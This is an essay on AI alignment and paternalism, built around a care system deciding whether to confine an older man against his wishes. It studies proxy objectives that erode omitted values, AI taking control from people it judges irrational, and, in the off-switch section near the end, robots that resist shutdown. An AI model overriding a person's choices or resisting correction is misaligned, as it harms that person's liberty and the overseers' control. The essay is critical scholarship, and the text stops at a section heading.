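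Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom defines it, doesn't settle what a mind with every human ability would do. But a machine that can think about ethics won't necessarily change its aims as a result. Designers who leave the aim to the machine are betting that moral truth exists and that the machine will find it and follow it.

They could be right about that and still dislike the result. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if moral truth is objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow that truth whether or not its designers want it to. If the truth supports hard paternalism, an ideally moral machine might confine the older man despite his informed refusal. Häggström recalls an extreme case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which pleasure is the only thing that matters morally and a perfectly moral machine might rearrange all available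 matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In some thought experiments, a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives people tumours so it can experiment on them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether a superintelligence would have such a primitive understanding of morality. When its author put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and said its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on situations from science fiction, found that a model understood the ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario. The paper suggests that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis.

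The thesis is about what an intelligent machine pursues and doesn't predict that it will fail to understand ethics, so these results don't refute it. A con artist is more dangerous when he understands exactly what his victims care about, so evidence that a system understands values has to be kept separate from evidence that those values guide its actions.

The evidence that LLMs can give good moral advice is fairly strong. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and asked it for its own advice. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly academics and clergy. Without knowing who had written the advice,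 they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's as similarly useful, with no significant difference. Asked to choose between the two, raters picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result is also compatible with experts preferring Appiah.

In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser when they had seen only the dilemma. Among people who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Much of people's initial distrust therefore came from not having seen the model's advice.

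*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared GPT-4o with Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than his. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such investigations because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

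The dilemmas have no answer key, so the ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers. Good writing can make advice seem wiser than it is. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier study in which people compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of university students. Meincke and colleagues partly avoided the problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style, but one essay can still be more persuasive than another in the same style.

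Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models predicted the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions were highly correlated with the ratings but clearly different from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. A model can therefore rank actions roughly as people do but misjudge how far apart they are, which is a serious weakness if it has to decide how much liberty to give up for a little more safety. The experiment used GPT-4o and an older model, and newer, more capable systems may predict better.

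Studies of advice can't show whether a model would act on what it knows. *MoReBench* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It tests how models reason as well as what they conclude, and 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy helped build it. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to decide for itself, for example as a research agent that could set aside scarce medicine for sick children. Even then, the model only describes what it would do.

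In Katz and Zamir's experiments with legal cases, the LLMs must have been able to recognise what was just whichever instruction they received, but justice had much influence on their decisions only when the instruction asked for it. This shows that a model's knowledge of what people value may not influence its choices when the instruction leaves those values out. It doesn't show that the models had bad aims, since companies train LLMs to follow instructions. A more direct test would be to give a care system control of a simulated door lock, reward it only for preventing falls, and see whether it ever left the door unlocked for the man's sake.

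### How a safety objective leads to confinement

SciFi-Benchmark includes an analysis of why fictional robots go wrong, based on 13,058 moments from 783 works that an LLM labelled. The most common reasons were a misinterpreted directive (14.8%) and utilitarian calculation (14.6%). Lack of empathy accounted for only 0.5%. These figures describe what writers imagine, but the two most common reasons fit the fear of confinement well, since a machine could confine people without disliking them if its directive made confinement the best option.

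Asimov's First Law is a directive of this kind. It covers harm through inaction and takes priority over orders, so if a robot could have put the older man somewhere safer, leaving him at home would count as a failure even if he refused to move. Because the law gives no weight to liberty, a robot that followed it literally would choose the option with the least expected harm, even if that option was far more restrictive and only slightly safer.

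An invented example shows the effect of giving liberty no weight. Suppose that the man has a 10% chance of serious harm each year if he stays at home with no changes. Sensors and daily visits would reduce it to 6%, and a locked ward to 3%. His liberty is scored as 1 at home with no changes, 0.9 with sensors and visits, and 0.2 on the ward. A machine that only minimises harm will choose the ward, and would do so even if the ward reduced the risk only to 5.9%, because his loss of liberty doesn't count in its choice.

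Now suppose that each percentage point of risk costs 1, and that the machine multiplies liberty by a weight, w. The score of each option is

score = w × liberty − risk in percentage points.

The weight is the yearly risk, in percentage points, that would be worth accepting to have full liberty instead of none. The best option depends on its value:

| Option | Yearly risk | Liberty | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 20 | Score if w = 50 |
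|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 10% | 1 | −8 | 10 | 40 |
| Sensors and visits | 6% | 0.9 | −4.2 | 12 | 39 |
| Locked ward | 3% | 0.2 | −2.6 | 1 | 7 |

The ward is better than sensors and visits when 0.2w − 3 is greater than 0.9w − 6, which happens when w is below about 4.3. Sensors and visits are better than staying at home without them when 0.9w − 6 is greater than w − 10, which happens when w is below 40. So the ward is best when w is below about 4.3, sensors and visits are best between about 4.3 and 40, and home without them is best above 40.

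A better forecast can change the decision. Suppose a more accurate system finds that sensors and visits would reduce the risk only to 9%. If w is 5, the best option changes from the sensors to the ward, but if w is 50, home is best with either forecast. The system can estimate the risks more precisely, but it can't find w in the accident records or the man's medical history.

A machine that counted loss of liberty as a harm would still have to decide how much weight to give it against other harms, such as whether being locked in is worse than breaking a hip. Counting it as a harm is therefore not enough to support the reply that a sensible machine would avoid confining people.

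An expert might supply the weight w. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist's answers to cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly it bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. She also marked the response she thought was right. The program then found a rule that explained her answers and could apply it to new cases. But it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, as ethicists often do. An ethicist who thinks w is 3 would send the man to the ward, while one who thinks it is 30 would install sensors. A machine that reproduced either one's judgement perfectly would not show which of them was right. The value the man himself would give w may matter most, but the machine would first have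 to learn it from him.

The example also assumes that the most restrictive option is the safest, which needs evidence from real wards. If confinement made him frailer, a machine designed only to keep him safe might leave him at home, but only to protect him from physical harm. If a new ward solved that problem, the machine would confine him there.

### Objectives that leave something out

Designers could add liberty to the objective and still leave out privacy or the company of friends. The problem of stating or teaching an objective that contains everything people care about is called value specification. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what can happen when an objective leaves something out.

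In their model, a person cares about L features of the world. A state of the world is a list of the amounts of each feature, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility, U(s), rises with every amount. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every amount, so once resources are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J of the features (J < L), and it gradually changes the world to increase the proxy as much as possible.

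The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, so it would not have settled yet.

This might still leave the person better off than before. The main theorem gives conditions under which it leaves them worse off, by any amount one cares to name. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u,

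{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the person eventually ends up with utility no higher than u, whichever J features the designer picked and whatever route the robot takes. The first condition tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further unit of something adds less relative to what it costs.

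Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented figures), for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the robot raises these two together and lowers the other two together, the total climbs to 20, when all four amounts are 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

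Early success is poor evidence that an objective is complete. If a care system's only objective were to prevent a man from falling, it might begin with a handrail and better lighting, which would make him safer without limiting his freedom. His family would be pleased. Once the system ran out of such improvements, it could prevent more falls only by restricting him.

The theorem requires a robot that keeps pursuing the same objective, without correction, for as long as there is anything left to gain. Real systems often stop much earlier. The theorem also assumes that every feature uses up resources that another feature could have used. If daily walks made the man stronger and less likely to fall, the system would have a safety reason to let him out. A legal minimum, such as a right to leave the ward each day, would limit how much liberty he could lose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*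 (2026) notes that when AI agents have exploited flaws in their objectives, the results, though unintended, have typically been benign. So the theorem gives a good reason to distrust a fixed, incomplete objective in a powerful system, but it doesn't show how much harm a particular care system would do.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to leave every omitted feature exactly as it found it. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain for the person. But a robot can hardly avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about.

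Another remedy is to let the person revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help much, because the robot could destroy much of one feature for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. It works if the robot doesn't waste resources, if it changes things slowly compared with how often the person checks, and if the proxy always contains the features the person cares about most at the time. The person must also remain able to change the objective. If a care system moved the man to a locked ward and also controlled his phone, he might be unable to correct it. Some researchers would also make the machine uncertain about its objective, which would give it a reason to defer to people.

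### Rewarding AI for preserving people's options

If nobody can list everything that people value, a machine could instead protect their ability to pursue whatever they turn out to value. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes making the protection of human agency an objective in its own right. It defines agency as the ability to choose goals for one's own well-being, with the means to achieve them and without domination by others.

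They argue that a machine that does what people intend is not safe enough, because it can change what people intend. If a care system keeps recommending television, the man may eventually want little else, and the system will then satisfy his wishes perfectly.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* tests the idea in a small simulation, which is also described in the paper's version on the discussion site LessWrong. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions whose values drift at random but are equally rewarding in the long run. An AI agent recommends the best action and also slightly nudges the actions' values. Even when the AI's influence was 200 times weaker than the random drift, the person came to choose almost only one action over 10,000 steps. The person also received much more reward than without the AI.

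The researchers built the AI's influence into the simulation, so the simulation can't show how often real systems narrow people's choices. It does show that a person's reward can rise while the variety of their choices shrinks. Whether that is a loss depends on whether variety matters apart from reward, and many people are glad they settled on one career or one spouse.

Mitelut and colleagues propose that an AI system estimate, before each action, which goals the person could still pursue after it, and penalize the action for any that would be lost. The penalty could be large enough to forbid any loss. The system would calculate the penalty separately from reward, so that it couldn't gradually trade away the person's agency for other things. A commenter on LessWrong objected that people already value agency, so a machine that learned human values properly would protect agency without a separate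 objective. One of the researchers replied that agency needs priority because human values are flexible, and nothing in human biology stops them from shrinking.

The omitted-value theorem partly supports both sides. Adding agency to an incomplete objective protects one more thing people care about, but it doesn't protect whatever the measure of agency leaves out. A measure that counted the man's available activities might not reflect that he had nobody to do them with.

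A strict ban on a machine removing options would also rule out many sensible safety measures, such as closing a stair gate so that a toddler can't go downstairs alone. Drug laws likewise take away the option of buying certain drugs, and the design of an electrical socket stops people from touching a live wire.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that a machine should count options over the long run. A fall that disabled the toddler would take away far more options than the gate does, and addiction can leave a person with few real choices. This is a good answer for the toddler because she doesn't understand stairs, but it is less convincing for an adult who knows the danger and wants to go down anyway. The machine therefore has to distinguish the mistakes a person is likely to make from choices that only look like mistakes because it would have chosen differently.

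The older man's case shows what counting over the long run involves. Take the same invented figures, and suppose that a serious harm would leave him with no liberty from the following year onward. If r is the yearly risk as a fraction and n is the number of years, his expected total liberty is

liberty × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] / r.

Over ten years, this comes to about 6.5 at home, 6.9 with sensors and visits, and 1.8 on the ward. The machine would reject the ward, which is a clear improvement on minimising harm, but it would install the sensors even if he hated them. Over two years, the totals are 1.9, 1.7 and 0.4, so it would leave him at home without sensors. Its choice changes at seven years. Someone has to decide how many years to count, and that decision now has much of the influence that w had before. A man of eighty-five may reasonably care more about the next two years than about the eight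 after that.

Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that calculating everyone's future agency would take an enormous amount of computation. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether people are losing agency, because people can feel in control when they are not. If the man insisted that he was freer without sensors, a machine that followed this advice could conclude that he was mistaken and install them.

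## Learning what a person wants and what is good for them

Before a system can conclude that the older man is mistaken about his own freedom, it needs a way to find out what he wants. It can use his words and his habits as guides. It might also estimate what he would choose if he knew more, and that estimate could contradict both.

### Six things an AI could serve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could serve: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being, and values.

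Suppose the man tells the system in his home, "Leave me alone about my falls." A system that followed instructions literally would stop the reminders, but might also fail to call an ambulance when he was lying on the kitchen floor. A system that served his intentions would understand that he objects to nagging, not rescue. Both systems would let him stay at home, because he has said plainly that he won't move. Gabriel thinks that understanding intentions is necessary but not enough. People form intentions based on bad information, and a fast-acting machine will meet situations that nobody has formed an intention about.

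A person's revealed preferences are the ones his behaviour shows. Suppose a man goes on living at home and keeps his alarm pendant in a drawer. A system that served his revealed preferences would leave him there without an alarm. But if he has never spent a night on the floor unable to get up, his behaviour doesn't show how much he would give up to avoid it. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and they adapt to what they have. If the man has stopped expecting visitors, he may show no sign of wanting company. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide, although developers still rely heavily on choices and clicks.

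The man's informed preferences are what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts. To serve them, a system would have to estimate what he would choose after seeing accurate figures on falls and visiting a modern care home. It could then move him, despite what he says and how he usually acts, on the ground that he would have agreed if informed. Gabriel points out that such a system has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences it observes, so it can't decide what to do from observation alone. The correction would not always make the man safer, because someone who knows all the facts may still want something dangerous.

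A system could instead promote his well-being, regardless of what he prefers. Gabriel includes health, security, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth in well-being, and thinks people disagree less about these goods than about what it is rational to want. But the goods conflict in the man's case. He would have more autonomy in his own kitchen but more security in a care home, so the system would again need a weight like w to compare them.

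Gabriel favours the last item on his list, values, meaning what the system morally ought to do according to an individual or a society. Moral principles can combine the other five items. Mill's harm principle, for example, would leave the man free to risk his own hip but not his neighbours' safety. Asimov's laws also combine obedience with protection, but a system following them would move him. So whether the system moves him depends on which principles the designers adopt and who chooses them. Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than trying to identify the true moral theory.

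*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that the norms of a role can also conflict, with no common measure for comparing them. A good carer protects people and respects their decisions, but the role doesn't determine how much protection would justify breaking a promise.

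### One refusal, two explanations

Most of these proposals treat a mistake differently from a considered choice, so a system has to determine which one the man's refusal is. An example with invented figures shows why this is difficult.

Suppose he has a 10% chance of serious harm each year at home and a 3% chance in a care home, so moving would reduce his yearly risk by seven percentage points. Let v be the extra yearly risk, in percentage points, that he would accept to keep his independence, and d the reduction he believes moving would bring. If he acts on his own values and beliefs, he refuses to move whenever v is greater than d.

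| Explanation | v | d | His decision | His decision if he knew that d is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He values independence | 20 | 7 | Refuses | Refuses |
| He underrates the danger | 4 | 1 | Refuses | Moves |

The refusal is the same in both rows. If the first explanation is right, moving him would override his considered values. If the second is right, he would have agreed to move had he known the facts, so a system that served his informed preferences would overrule him for the sake of his own values. A relative who wants him to move therefore has an incentive to favour the second explanation, and so does a machine whose objective is to prevent falls.

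One way to find out might be to watch him more closely. Researchers already use a technique called inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people are trying to achieve from what they do. The technique's largest published application, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Such methods usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. That may be reasonable for a drive to work, but the older man's family disputes whether he is choosing well.

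Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without some such assumption, behaviour cannot separate a person's values from his errors. They write

p(R) = π,

where R stands for what the person values and π for what he would do in every possible situation. The planner, p, is the process that turns his values into actions, and it includes all his biases and blunders. An observer can see only π.

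Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any values R, some planner produces π from R. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever values it is given. For example, a planner that always keeps the man at home is equally consistent with his loving the house and hating it. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation, so observing him more would not help.

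Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here. Take any sensible explanation of the man's behaviour, then reverse both his values and his planner. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs, so it is hardly more complicated than the original. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a man who wants to stay at home and does so from a man who wants to move into a care home but reliably does the opposite of what he wants.

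Some poor explanations are probably even simpler than the true one. One is that the man values exactly whatever he does, so he never makes a mistake and nobody should ever overrule him. A realistic explanation is complicated because it has to include how badly he misjudges each kind of risk and in which moods. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and offer it as a conjecture.

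People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what someone is likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An LLM has probably absorbed many of these assumptions, because the text it learned from is full of people explaining and criticising each other's choices. It would therefore rule out the idea that the man secretly longs for a care home. But a sensible neighbour might offer either explanation in the table, so common sense is not enough to choose between them.

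### What could decide between the explanations

Economists have a similar problem when they try to infer both preferences and beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe several solutions, each of which adds something to the data.

An observer can assume that people's beliefs are accurate. In the example, d would then be 7, so the man must value independence highly and his refusal should stand. Or an observer can assume that the person's goal is already known. Researchers have worked out what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win the game. If a care system similarly assumed that the man values independence only as much as the average person does, and the average v were 4, it would conclude that he underrates the danger. Under either assumption, the observer would decide the case without examining the man himself.

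A better approach is to observe the same person in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough to recover a person's goals, if the same actions have sufficiently different results in each. Suppose that sleeping downstairs would cut the man's yearly risk by five percentage points without affecting his independence, and that he would accept two points of risk to avoid the nuisance. If he judges risks accurately, he will move his bed. If he sees only a seventh of the danger, as in the second row of the table, he will think the move saves less than one point and leave the bed where it is. His electric heater is similar evidence, because he bought it after falling twice with the coal, which suggests that he takes the danger seriously.

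This test depends on assumptions too. He might underrate the danger of stairs but not of coal, or refuse to sleep downstairs because his wife died in that room. The proof about two environments also assumes that the person pursues his goals well in both. If his errors can take any form, observing him in more environments will not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

A person's reasons for a choice can show what they want when the choice alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could see her reasoning would know what she wanted. The older man's family can ask him what he thinks his chance of a serious fall is. If he says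 "about one in ten" and explains why he would rather take that risk, the second explanation becomes much less likely. His family still has to assume that he is being candid, but that is a far smaller assumption than one about his rationality in general.

Other researchers are more hopeful about inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, which would explain many biases as reasonable shortcuts and rule out some absurd explanations of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a person's values support one another, so a machine can infer new ones from those it already knows. If the man values his garden and his neighbours' visits, the machine can infer that he values living where he has both.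 This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but the machine must first know some of his values accurately and assume that he also values what helps him achieve them.

The man may also have no settled preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that when options are so different that a person prefers neither, his choice cannot reveal his values. The man may have said no only because he had to give an answer. If so, a system that reports a hidden preference for either option is wrong.

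A machine confident that a person was making mistakes would have a reason to intervene. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann draw what they call the darker conclusion, that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". In their model, whenever a person isn't perfectly rational, the machine can gain by replacing his decisions with better ones. They acknowledge that the model doesn't yet include self-determination, so it leaves out the loss to a person who values making the decision himself.

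### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Hospitals already have to infer what some patients want. When a patient cannot make a decision, for example because they are unconscious, a surrogate decides for them. Under the usual rule, the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write down their wishes in advance, and the documents that do exist often don't cover the situation that arises. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that often no option is medically superior, because the right treatment depends on how the patient would weigh the risks. Many surrogates find these decisions very stressful.

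*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses and their surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Researchers could check these predictions because the patients could speak for themselves, but nobody can check a prediction of what an unconscious patient would have said.

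*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. Whether 68% is better than chance depends on the base rate, as with the predictions about defendants. The paper also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. This limits any method, human or machine, because even a perfect record of what a patient wanted last year may be out of date.

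The patient preference predictor would replace or supplement the surrogate's guess with a statistical forecast. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the version Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatment they would want in various illnesses. For a new patient, a model would use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate how likely the patient is to want each treatment. Rid and Wendler thought such a model could match the accuracy of surrogates for an average person. But the forecast would be wrong for a man who disagrees with most people of his age and religion.

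In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that could pick up such differences. They would train an LLM further on what the patient had written, such as emails and posts, then ask it what he would choose. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the family can read these writings directly, and with more context, if they show what the patient would want, and that if they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer but will at best draw on what similar people want.

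The dilemma is strongest when the evidence is a single clear statement, such as an email in which the patient says he never wants to be on a ventilator. It is weaker when the evidence is small hints in twenty years of messages, which no family could read in the two days before a decision. Even then, a program that found the relevant messages and showed them to the family would keep most of the benefit. The family could also see when there were no relevant messages, which a fluent answer in the patient's own style would hide.

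*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* expects AI to be more reliable than existing surrogates overall, but acknowledges that research has yet to show how the two compare at predicting patients' preferences. A fair test would ask people who can still speak what they would want, hide their answers from both their relatives and the model, and compare the two sets of predictions with each other and with the base rate. It would also repeat the questions a year later. LLMs' accuracy in diagnosis is weak evidence of how well they would do on this test, because a scan that reveals a tumour doesn't show whether the patient would want it treated.

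### Predicting a decision and making one

Even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice is open to the objection that it is not the patient's own decision. If a program could predict with certainty how a woman would vote, submitting a ballot for her would still take something from her, because people do not govern their own lives when someone else predicts their choices and carries them out.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that surrogates ought to act on the answer. Better prediction helps only with the factual question. Someone can accept the prediction and still think that the family should decide, perhaps because the patient would have wanted his daughter to make the choice even if she got it wrong.

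Defenders of prediction can reply that an unconscious patient cannot make the decision, so nobody is taking it from him. Someone has to decide, and a decision that matches his values respects the life he led better than one that matches his doctor's values. This is a good reply for patients who cannot speak, but it doesn't apply to the older man, who can. A system that predicts he would agree to move can ask him, and if he says no, his answer is better evidence of his decision than the prediction.

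The risk is that predictions from a tool built for unconscious patients will start to be weighed against what conscious patients say they want. A commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Artificial intelligence paternalism* (2023), raises a similar worry about algorithms that predict the goals of a patient's care and calls for safeguards before hospitals use them.

### What people would want if they knew more

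If a system is allowed to correct one factual error on a person's behalf, it could go on to correct all of them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an extreme version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his version, a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It should act only where people's wishes would then agree.

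The idea is attractive when it requires only a small correction to what a person believes. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B gives him what he wanted, and he would agree as soon as he opened it. If the older man refuses to move only because he thinks the care home bans visitors, correcting that belief is just as simple.

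The main difficulty with this idea arises when the machine imagines larger changes to a person, because there are many ways to improve someone and they may lead to different wishes. Suppose the machine imagines the older man with perfect knowledge and much more time to think. He may become cautious if he first learns what a broken hip is like, or more determined to stay at home if he first learns how residents feel in their second year of care. A wiser version of him might fear death less and take more risks, or value his remaining years more and take fewer. The machine has to choose which changes count as improvements, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it cannot infer that choice from his behaviour.

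Yudkowsky expected extrapolated wishes to conflict in places, and wanted the machine to hold back where they did. That limits the damage only if the machine detects the conflict, and a machine that tried only one route of extrapolation would find none. The man also cannot check the result. He can confirm that he wanted the diamond, but he may not recognise the wishes of someone who has thought for a thousand years longer.

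### When correcting a mistake is unjustified paternalism

Suppose the family settles on the second explanation, that the man underrates the danger. That doesn't settle whether they may overrule him. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) answer this question with the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. This approach judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy, seeing friends and controlling their surroundings.

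London and Heidari set two minimum conditions for any permissible interaction between an AI system and a person. The person must keep the real option of living above a basic threshold in each of the most important capabilities. The system must also leave open the lives that he himself considers best. If Q is the set of lives open to him beforehand, Q′ the set open to him afterwards, and M the lives in Q that no other option beats by his own values, then

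for every b in M, there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

Here v is a list of ratings, one for each thing he cares about, and ≥ means at least as good on every item. Suppose he rates independence and company out of ten. His own home scores (9, 3), his daughter's house (5, 7) and a locked ward (1, 6). His daughter's house beats the ward on both ratings, but neither house beats the other on both, so both houses are in M. A system that made it impossible for him to stay at home would break the condition, because no remaining option would give him as much independence, even if it gave him more company. This test doesn't let a large enough gain in one good outweigh a loss in another without his agreement, whereas a machine that weighs liberty against risk with a single number does.

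The ratings must reflect his considered values, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing preferences. They describe a person so wrapped up in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train. His friend pulls him off, and he is annoyed until she explains. London and Heidari think that paternalism toward a competent adult is justified only in cases like this, where four conditions hold:

- The person who interferes knows what the other would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
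- He is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way to tell him in the circumstances.
- The interference imposes no greater burden than the risk it averts.

If any of these fails, the paternalism is unjustified. For example, the friend would not have been justified in stopping the whole train, or in pulling him off it if he had meant to go downtown.

The older man's case fails the test under either explanation. If he values independence, he isn't missing any information that would change his mind. If he underrates the danger, there is time to show him the figures, so his mistake does not yet justify moving him. London and Heidari also warn that people who interfere are often wrong about the other person's values. Their example is someone who installs a monitoring system to keep another person safe when that person cares more about privacy.

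The test is harder to apply if he hears the figures and doesn't believe them. His son could say that telling him has proved impossible, while his daughter could say that he has been told and has made his choice. The man could avoid that argument by setting the limits himself while things are calm. London and Heidari describe people who install software that stops them from sending messages when drunk, and older adults who ask an AI system to cut off calls from suspected scammers. He could agree now that after a third serious fall he will try a care home for a month, with the right to come back.

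## Deciding when to overrule a person

An agreement made in advance covers only the situations the older man thought of. Suppose he is about to go out one winter morning when the front steps are icy, and the system in his home controls the door lock. The system has uncertain estimates of how likely he is to fall and how much the outing matters to him. It could lock the door, do nothing, or suggest that he stay in and let him decide.

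AI researchers have used simple mathematical models to study when a machine that is trying to help someone does best, by its own calculations, to defer to that person. Deferring means leaving the decision to the person even when the machine's own estimate of the best choice is different.

### The off-switch game

The best-known model began as a study of whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if the robot's goal is to benefit a human but it is unsure what would benefit her.

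The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one possible action, such as keeping someone indoors. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, giving the human no chance to stop it. The payoff is U.
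- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is the human's benefit. Suppose that the human is perfectly rational, so she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's expected payoffs, with E again standing for the average, are

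acting: E[U]; switching off: 0; waiting: E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting keeps every gain and avoids every loss, so it is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the decision theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

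*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

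A robot can gain by waiting before it acts because what a person does is connected to what is good for her. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the action would be bad for her. If lightning switched the robot off, that would reveal nothing about whether the action was a mistake, so a robot that modelled her as a random event would never gain by waiting.

### How much human error a machine will tolerate

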